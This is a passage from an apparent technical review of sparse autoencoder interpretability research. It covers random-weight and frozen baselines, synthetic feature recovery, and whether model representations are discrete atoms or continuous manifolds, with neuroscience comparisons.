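Bricken and colleagues had already run a version of the random-weights experiment on their small one-layer model. They found that latents were much less interpretable when the weights were random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each network:

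- the trained network
- the network at its original random starting point, before any training
- a network with fresh random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that a network looks up for each token before its first layer)
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with new random noise each time the token appeared

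The control matters because it gives a word a different vector each time the word enters the network, so a latent cannot consistently respond to "papers", for example.

Interpretability scores were similar for the trained network and all three random ones, and much lower for the control. Heap and colleagues present the scores as curves, but a machine-written summary on Papernotes gives AUROC figures for the largest model of 0.79 for the trained network, 0.87 to 0.88 for the random ones and 0.50 for the control. If those figures are right, the random networks did slightly better than the trained one. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar in trained and random networks. The random networks with matched weight statistics resembled the trained network more closely than the network with its original starting weights did, so some of these measures may respond to the scale of the weights.

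According to Papernotes, the smallest model still showed the gap that Bricken and colleagues had found, but the gap closed as the models got larger. Heap and colleagues found a larger difference when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network but stayed low in random networks.

In the largest model with random weights, one latent in layer 28 was active on the token "lat", whether it came from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Some latents from the trained network were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The random networks did not produce latents like these. An average interpretability score does not show this difference, because a latent for a single token is also easy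 to describe.

A random network can produce such latents for a simple reason. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of feature directions, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths zᵢ are the same. If they were sparse before, they still are, and we can use an autoencoder to look for them.

Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated sparse sums of 512 features in 256 dimensions, as well as Gaussian noise, and passed both through small random networks with a ReLU. Before this step, an autoencoder could reconstruct the sparse data with far fewer active latents than the noise. Afterwards, the two were almost equally easy to reconstruct. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open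 which explanation matters more for language models.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusion when they revised their paper. The first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), explicitly does not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what training adds. One of its further checks supports blaming the score rather than the autoencoders. When Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor autoencoders, with a tiny dictionary and only four active latents, reconstruction became clearly worse but interpretability scores hardly changed.

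### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four autoencoder designs on these vectors: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each had exactly 3,200 latents and a sparsity level of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

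In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. The other three designs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding only 3. Yet their explained variance was about 0.67, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average vector and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

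A rough calculation shows why wrong directions can still reconstruct well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.33. Using that direction removes about 11% of the vector's squared length. If each later step does about as well on the remainder, 20 steps remove roughly 90%. A large random dictionary with a good selection rule can therefore exceed an explained variance of 0.67 even if it contains no true features.

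In the more realistic setting, the most common feature was active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Differences in how often features occur explain much of the gap between reconstruction and recovery here. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features supply about 59% of all activity, while the rarest 58% supply less than 2%. An autoencoder could therefore miss more than half of the features and barely increase its reconstruction error. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, since a rare feature could be the one that matters for safety.

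The experiment shows that a method can reconstruct the data well and still get almost all the units wrong, even when the researcher knows the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. The 7–9% is not an estimate for real language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real ones are probably correlated. It is also unknown how many features a real layer has, or whether the layer is a sum of features at all.

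### Frozen directions in a real network

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training they restricted. The frozen decoder kept its random directions throughout training. The frozen encoder kept the random weights that help determine which inputs activate each latent, and learned only thresholds and decoder directions. The soft-frozen decoder could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

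The abstract says that these baselines match trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The figures come from different baselines. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. The abstract doesn't assign the interpretability score to a baseline, but the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything, as these results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

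| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the decoder favoured directions along which the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance fell to 0.430.

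Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the baselines match the trained autoencoders therefore overstates the results as a whole. But the gaps in probing were often small. The best baseline fell short of the trained autoencoder by between 0.2% and 9.5%, depending on the layer and design, so learning the entire dictionary improved probing only modestly.

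The interpretability comparison is hard to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues ran it once, with 200 latents per autoencoder. When Chanin scored one autoencoder repeatedly with the same number of latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01. A gap of 0.02 could be mostly noise, or the real difference could be somewhat larger.

The editing scores on the other two layers, layer 19 of Gemma and the Llama layer, are weak evidence that the baselines match trained autoencoders. The RAVEL score is the average of how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended attribute and always leaves the others alone. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on these layers, so even the fully trained autoencoders did little or no better than an edit that does nothing.

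### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, so it matters how much its directions could learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost orthogonal to any particular feature direction t. Training could therefore produce

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

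This direction has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. It has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any latent, and it is true that a latent in the soft-frozen decoder would almost never align completely with a feature. But a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance, and several latents together can do better. If four latents each have a similarity of 0.6 with the same feature and their remaining parts are random and unrelated, their sum has a similarity of 0.83, because the random parts partly cancel. With ten latents it is 0.92. These autoencoders had about 160 latents active at a time, and the editing test learns which latents to change, so it could use such groups.

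Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. If a latent must keep a similarity of at least τ with its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of at most √(1 − τ²) with a feature orthogonal to that direction. The table below adds this maximum to their results. All rows use uniformly random starting directions.

| Required similarity with start | Reachable similarity with a feature | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
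|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95. But allowing directions to turn by only 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the gap in editing between frozen and trained autoencoders. These small adjustments seem to carry a lot of information about the network, so the success of the soft-frozen decoder does not show that random directions are enough for editing.

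Probing does not follow this pattern, and an experiment by Chanin suggests why. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent added a direction that belonged to another. Probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both tests depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. Editing does use the directions, and its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

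Both the frozen and the soft-frozen decoder leave the encoder free to learn, so their good scores for probing and interpretability come from the encoder's training. The result is still surprising, because the encoder had to find activation patterns that suited directions it did not choose, and many of those patterns were readable. But the frozen encoder is the better null model for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

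Chanin also tested an autoencoder with random weights throughout, tuned to have the same number of active latents as the trained one. It scored lower on all six benchmarks, including interpretability (0.694 against 0.790) and editing (0.291 against 0.697). Probes using five latents still reached an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained autoencoder. Someone who compared that accuracy only with the 0.5 expected from guessing might mistake a random projection for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

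### Uninformative tests and unreal units

If trained and random structure get the same score, the test doesn't distinguish them, but this doesn't show that the units in the trained network are unreal. Suppose 90% of real units and 85% of units from a null model pass some test. Someone who starts at even odds that a unit is real should move only to 51% after a pass but to 40% after a failure, so a failure can still give some reason to reject a unit.

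Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Their synthetic experiment comes closer to showing that units are wrong, because the true features are known and most latents fail to match them. The experiments on real activations can't include this check because the true features are unknown.

The meaning of a tie also depends on which null model produced it. A latent for the word "trainers" in a network with random weights reflects a real regularity in the text. It may also be a real structure in the activations, since the same word keeps producing similar vectors. But it can't be a variable that the network learned to compute, because the network was never trained. If a similar latent appears in a trained network, its label supports the claims about the text and the activations but leaves open whether the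 network learned to compute it. Evidence of learning has to come from something that random weights do not reproduce, such as descriptions that hold across many different tokens, or from tests of how later layers use the latent.

Most of these comparisons average over a dictionary, while researchers usually want to know about one latent. They could compare that latent with a null model by measuring what share of null latents score at least as well. An interpretability threshold of 0.7 would be a poor choice, because nearly a third of the latents with random activation patterns exceed it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new autoencoder design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each test separately. Claims about directions need a fully frozen baseline as well as the soft-frozen one, because a tie with the soft-frozen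 baseline alone could mean either that the directions do not matter or that a small rotation was enough to learn them.

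## Is the unit discrete, or a slice of something continuous?

By design, a sparse autoencoder always returns separate latents, even if the network represents something continuous. For temperature, it might return one latent for frost and another for heat. Before calling either latent a unit of the network, a researcher has to check whether the network itself separates frost from heat or whether the autoencoder divided a continuous range.

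### Gaps, groups and in-between values

"Discrete" can mean three things here. A latent's activation may be either on or off, with a gap between the two. The directions of many latents or neurons may fall into separate groups. Or the represented quantity may have no intermediate values, as with the days of the week. One kind can occur without the others. For example, the number of characters in a line of text is always a whole number, but a network can place these numbers along a smooth curve.

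| What may be discrete | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Plot how strongly the activation vectors point along the latent's direction, and look for two peaks | The autoencoder's threshold can create the gap |
| Directions | Look for clusters, then repeat the analysis on unclustered random directions with the same overall spread | Most clustering methods return groups even when the data have none |
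| Quantity | Give the network inputs that fall between two categories | A mixture of two separate units can also land in between |

A threshold can easily create a gap in a latent's activations. Suppose the strength along the latent's direction follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 is off for 97.7% of inputs and has a value above 2 for the rest. A histogram of its activations is empty between 0 and 2, although the activation vectors have no gap there. Researchers therefore have to look for two peaks in the values from before the autoencoder applies its threshold.

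Two peaks in the raw strengths can still come from the choice of texts. A collection of weather reports from Alaska in January and Egypt in July would make temperature look like two categories. Interference can also hide a real gap. If a feature adds 0 or 1 to the strength equally often, and other features add bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation above 0.5, the two peaks merge into one.

### The weekday circle

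The best-known continuous candidate came from clustering latents. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reasoned that an autoencoder would probably represent a circle with many latents that point to different places around it, and that neighbouring latents would have similar directions. Two latents could cover the circle's plane, but both would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

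They therefore grouped latents into clusters by linking those whose directions had a high cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors from its latents alone and plotted them along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster. Other clusters showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the whole cluster was active, which makes the complete shape closer to a cone.

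Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and found few others that they could interpret. They don't know whether such structures are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

The circle is not obviously continuous. The days sit at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided polygon, with nothing between neighbours. But the texts behind these plots named whole days and months, so intermediate points were unlikely to appear. Engels and colleagues wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected their activation vectors from layer 30 of Mistral onto the plane in which the plain weekday names varied most. The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

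This shows that the network can represent times between the named days, but seven separate units could produce the same result. "Very early on Monday" might activate a Monday unit strongly and a Sunday unit weakly, which would also put the vector between the two corners. In principle, the distance from the centre distinguishes these cases. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the arc between two neighbouring days is at distance 1, while the midpoint of the straight line between them is at distance 0.90. For neighbouring months, the midpoint of the line is at distance 0.97. Engels and colleagues show the positions only as a plot, and the radius of their circles also depends on how strongly the day is present, so a difference this small would be hard to detect.

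### A curve for counting characters

A quantity with many closely spaced values gives a better test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens and cannot see the layout, so it has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break. The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

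Gurnee and colleagues analysed the model with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents responded to the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, and another from about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two of the ten were active, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. They compare these latents to place cells, neurons in mammals that are active when the animal is in a particular location.

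They then averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a long twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among them. The curve is a manifold, a shape that may bend through many dimensions but looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space from close up. One number is enough to give a position on the curve, even though the curve bends through six dimensions.

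When the researchers rebuilt the averages from the ten latents alone, the result followed the curve closely but had slight kinks near the latents' directions. The ten latents serve as fixed points for the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents give the positions between them.

A single weighted sum of the activations predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a researcher who ran only that test might have missed the curve and concluded that the model stores the count along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model would use a rippling curve in a few dimensions as a compromise. Giving every count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions, while a straight line would place different counts too close together to tell apart reliably.

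The count is discrete, but this layer does not separate neighbouring counts cleanly. Classifiers trained to read the exact count had a typical error of about five characters. The boundaries between latents also do not fall at counts with any special meaning. Gurnee and colleagues still regard the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The latents helped them discover the mechanism, and the curve made some later steps easier to understand because they no longer had to track interactions among many small pieces. But the geometric analysis took more work and required knowing which quantity to look for.

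### How autoencoders divide a manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this division more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They extend the linear representation hypothesis by treating an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a single direction with a variable strength. They adopt the extended hypothesis as a working assumption and admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

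An autoencoder could represent a manifold in several ways. In one, called capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths give the position. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, and few are active together. Dilution is between the two: many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

To detect these cases, they recorded which latents were on or off together and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

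p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, hᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. Positive links within a group suggest capture, negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

In artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, an autoencoder captured the shapes best with about 4 active latents. It shattered them with fewer and diluted them with more. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For quantities such as temperature, colour, days and years, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The improvement levelled off only after adding many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, so they place these autoencoders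 in the dilution regime.

The division can be complicated. For years, most autoencoders learned some latents that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, TopK autoencoders tended to divide the space by angle into regions with different most active latents, while autoencoders with a standard sparsity penalty divided it with straight boundaries. The network was the same in both cases, so at least the exact boundaries came from the method.

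Their results also cast doubt on using similar directions to find such groups. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of sorting them. Links in the Ising model and how often one latent was active when another was separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did not separate them. Nine latents make a small test, but the failure makes sense because latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

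A group of latents connected by Ising links may still be discrete. "Cat" and "dog" latents would have a negative link if texts rarely mentioned both, and so would seven separate weekday units. The method finds latents that belong together, but a researcher still has to test for intermediate values between them.

### Blocks instead of single directions

If the problem is that autoencoders can return only single directions, one remedy is to let them return groups of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the directions into blocks of b dimensions. On each input, the method keeps the k most active blocks and switches off the rest, but the activation can take any position within an active block. The overall strength of a block measures how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variety of the concept is present, such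 as a curve at a particular orientation.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial sums of known shapes. Three versions of it recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The data suited the method because they had the kind of structure it assumes. The score also matches each shape to a single learned unit, so an autoencoder that spreads a circle over several latents scores lower, even if those latents together reconstruct the circle well.

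Real activations have no known shapes to compare with, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to transmit the activation vectors to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify the active units. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three dimensions, identifying the same 30 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. However, larger blocks require the method to transmit more numbers for each active block.

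On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions were usually best. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. By Dennett's standard, this is good evidence that multidimensional blocks are real patterns in the activations. It isn't evidence that they are continuous, because a block containing seven separate points for the weekdays could also shorten the description.

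Curves in images are a stronger case, because an experimenter can rotate a curve by any angle. Earlier researchers found neurons in Inception v1 that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and a later study found autoencoder latents that fill most of the gaps between them. Fel and colleagues trained a block method on the same network and found one block that was active at every orientation. As they turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution moved around a closed loop. Three regular patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of the variance in that contribution.

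Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve latents are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. That conclusion is too strong, at least for the latents' narrow responses, because the network's neurons, which don't depend on the method of analysis, also respond to narrow ranges. The layer's activity can lie on one continuous loop while individual neurons cover different parts of it.

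Other examples in the paper are less informative about continuity. One block in DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and synthetic images optimised for positions between the two change smoothly from leaves to florets. But optimisation will produce some image for any target, including positions that no photograph occupies. In another experiment, the researchers moved an artificial sun around 3D models and found a block whose strength followed the brightness. Brightness is a single number, so one direction with a varying strength could represent it. The disagreement is about quantities such as orientation, where the direction itself changes as the quantity varies.

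### The reply from atomic features

Peng and colleagues, who argue that representations consist of atomic features, accept that activation vectors can form circles and other manifolds but deny that this is evidence against atomic features. If the strengths of these features contain all the information in an activation vector, then the same shapes should appear in the strengths alone, without the directions.

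They tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They gave it all 366 calendar dates, including 29 February, and chose twelve month-related latents from an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. For each date, they kept only the activations of those twelve latents, not their directions. The principal components of these activations reproduced the geometric structure seen in the full vectors.

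They did the same for colours. The inputs were the 374 web colour codes left after removing duplicates and pale or dark shades. Eight latents were enough to recover the colour manifold. The same latents were active on paintings and on texts about colours in several languages, so they were not just responding to patterns of characters in the codes.

A simplified calendar shows how separate atoms can produce a circle. Suppose twelve month atoms have mutually orthogonal directions. If each date activated only one atom, the months would all be equally far apart, and no plane would show them in order. Now suppose each date activates two neighbouring months in proportions that shift steadily, so that a date a quarter of the way from January to February has strengths of 0.75 for January and 0.25 for February. Only neighbouring months now occur together, and the two largest principal components,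 which contain about 27% of the variance, show the dates moving around a twelve-sided ring. Since the directions are orthogonal, the ring comes entirely from the pattern of co-activation.

Peng and colleagues also attribute clusters of similar directions to a dictionary that is too small or allows too few active latents, so that each latent mixes a shared atom with a more specific one. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco locations near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If Peng and colleagues are right, these directions all contain a common atom for the region. In a test with 22 latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The larger dictionary also allowed more active latents, 128 instead of 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect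 of size.

The date and colour results are evidence against the claim that a manifold rules out atoms, but they are weak evidence for atoms, because someone who believed in a continuous circle would expect the same results. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an autoencoder that reconstructs activation vectors well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its own activations, even if it has cut a continuous shape into pieces. The ten character-count latents also reproduce a curve, and Gurnee and colleagues take them to be pieces of it. Peng and colleagues selected their latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so they show that a small group of latents can carry the shape, not that any suitable group would.

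### Telling a continuum from correlated atoms

Several proposed tests can rule out unrelated categories but not correlated atoms. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from bell curves with different means, and the model's predictions came to match each distribution. They then trained linear classifiers on the activation vectors to identify which of nine means, from 300 to 700, had been used to generate a list.

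The classifiers for neighbouring means had similar directions. Sarfati and colleagues could build a good classifier for 350 from those for other means, without training it. A classifier that separated 300 from 350 also worked for nearby pairs, but became less accurate for pairs further away. They argue that classifiers for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not behave this way, because these categories have no natural order. But a row of atoms with overlapping ranges could also have similar neighbours and allow interpolation.

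Looking for kinks is a more promising test. If the network mixed a small number of atoms, its activation vectors would follow straight lines between atoms, with a kink at each one. In the character-counting study, the averaged activation vectors curved more smoothly than their reconstruction from ten latents. This is evidence against those ten latents being the network's exact units, although averaging over many texts could have smoothed out some kinks.

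Larger dictionaries provide another test. An autoencoder with more latents should divide a continuous quantity into finer pieces, and different autoencoders may divide it in different places. If the units are atoms, their number and boundaries should stay the same. Months are a poor choice here because the wording already supplies the boundaries. For example, 31 January and 1 February are a day apart but contain different month names. Character counts and curve orientations have no such labels. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width. This result fits the atomic view better than the lack of kinks does. But a continuous representation might also produce a stable set of pieces if the network's count is too imprecise for finer divisions to improve the reconstruction much.

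None of these tests can rule out correlated atoms if their number is unlimited. With twelve atoms evenly spaced around a circle, straight lines between neighbours depart from the circle by at most 3.4% of its radius. With fifty, the maximum is 0.2%, which noise would easily hide. The correlated-atoms hypothesis is therefore testable only if it specifies in advance how many atoms there are or which values each one covers. Otherwise "a continuum" and "many atoms with overlapping ranges" describe the same activation vectors, and we can choose between them only by which description is shorter or by how later layers use the representation.

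### Clustered and category-free neurons

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about whether neurons fall into types. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014), Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on sights and sounds. They treated each neuron's pattern of responses as a direction and measured the angles between it and its nearest neighbours. If neurons came in types, these angles would be smaller than those among random directions, but they weren't. Responses to different parts of the task seemed to be mixed randomly across neurons.

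In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for another area, the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in judging value. They recorded from it while rats performed a task that combined perception with rewards of different sizes. They found that the neurons clustered into distinct groups, and that each group's responses matched a particular variable in a model of the decision, such as confidence. They proposed that the neurons form a sparse code with more elements than necessary, which is close to what a sparse autoencoder assumes about activation vectors.

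The null model matters in such tests. If responses vary much more along some axes than others, neurons will have close neighbours even if they form no types, so a comparison with purely random directions can wrongly suggest that types exist. Hirokawa and colleagues used a version of the angle test whose random directions have the same overall spread as the real ones. The two studies also examined different brain areas and tasks, so both could be right.

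*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) adds a check on what the clusters mean. Its algorithm groups neurons once without using the candidate variables and once by the variable each neuron encodes, then measures how well the two groupings agree beyond chance. A researcher could do the same with latents by clustering them once by activity and once by label.

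Sometimes the answer makes little difference. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each neuron a single decision variable and found that different layers of mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent these variables differently. The layers still differed when they allowed a neuron to encode several variables.

The visual system contains both discrete groups of neurons and continuous variation. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues arranged mouse neurons from earlier recordings by how similarly they responded to moving patterns. Neurons from the retina formed clear clusters that matched known cell types, while responses in the visual cortex changed gradually from one neuron to the next. Biologists can also identify the retinal cell types in other ways, which gives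 the clusters independent support that autoencoder latents usually lack.

Bertram and colleagues applied the same analysis to an artificial network that predicts the activity of mouse visual neurons. Its units were most clustered in the readout layer, just before the output. Almost every cluster there contained units from only one feature map, a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image, so the clusters reflected the network's architecture. The output layer formed a continuous arrangement much like that of the visual cortex, even though its values are weighted sums of the clustered readout units. A continuous arrangement in one layer can therefore arise from separate groups of units in the layer before it.

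## Can the unit be broken into smaller parts?

The weekday circle takes up two dimensions of a layer, and the character-count curve takes up six. A researcher could treat either as a single multidimensional unit or as several smaller units. Researchers call a unit irreducible if it cannot be split further, but the term is unclear unless they specify which ways of splitting it are allowed.

If the seven days of the week are placed around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), each day is the sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part. Geometrically, the plane splits into two lines, as any plane does. But the two parts are not statistically independent, because when the horizontal part is 1, the vertical part must be 0.

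An autoencoder can split a circle in another way. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a forum post that followed up on the study that found the circles, examined GPT-2 on sentences ending in the name of a month. The latents of an ordinary autoencoder seemed to point directly at clusters of individual months. The month circle therefore breaks into pieces if sparse sums are allowed, even though no pair of axes separates it into independent parts.

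| Permitted split | A unit is reducible if | Weekday circle |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | It takes up more than one dimension | Reducible to two axes |
| Statistical | A rotation separates it into parts that are independent or never active together | Irreducible |
| Sparse | One or a few directions from a larger set reproduce each of its values | Reducible to seven days |
| Causal | Later layers can process its parts separately | Depends on the task |

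Peng and colleagues use a version of the sparse criterion. They compare dictionaries by their size and by the largest number of features needed to describe any one input, without considering independence. Seven atoms, one for each day of the week, make a dictionary of size 7 that needs one feature per day. Two axes make a dictionary of size 2 that generally needs both features, so neither dictionary is better on both measures.

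### Removing one direction

The geometric version has a simple test. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies it to the information about sounds that a model needs for choices such as "a" or "an". The researchers trained a linear classifier on token embeddings, which gave them a direction d₁. They removed that direction from each embedding e,

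e′ = e − (e · d₁)d₁

and trained a second classifier on what was left. In all three models they tested, the second classifier did no better than chance, and a nonlinear classifier also stayed near chance. The property therefore took up only one dimension of the embeddings. The weekday circle would fail this test, because the vertical positions still distinguish many of the days after the horizontal axis is gone.

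### Why the permitted splits need a limit

Some transformations split units that no rotation can split. The cone-shaped weekday representation is an example. In polar coordinates, each point has an angle, which gives the day, and a radius, which gives the strength. If the strength doesn't depend on the day, these two coordinates are independent, so the cone is reducible.

If every nonlinear transformation is allowed, finding independent coordinates is not evidence that a unit has smaller parts, because any continuous cloud of points has such coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for causal tests that match a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the maps between states and variables are unrestricted. In experiments with nonlinear maps, swapping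 a supposed variable changed the output as the algorithm predicted over 80% of the time, even in networks with random weights.

### Separable units and mixtures

Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. They treat a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for each input on which it is active. The feature f is reducible if some rotation R and constant shift c turn it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

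- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the parts are never active together. On some share of the inputs, b is exactly zero and only a varies.

Their example of a mixture is dog breeds, with one axis per breed and only one axis active at a time. Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Bereska and Gavves propose extending this definition to abstract features that do not correspond to any pattern in the input, by looking for independent components within the model's representations.

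Engels and colleagues use the definition to revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of many sparse, irreducible features, each with a few dimensions that are nearly orthogonal to those of the others. They prove that a layer can still hold exponentially many such features, but in their lower bound the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the number of dimensions per feature, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for lines. If the bound is close to the true limit, networks are under strong pressure to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

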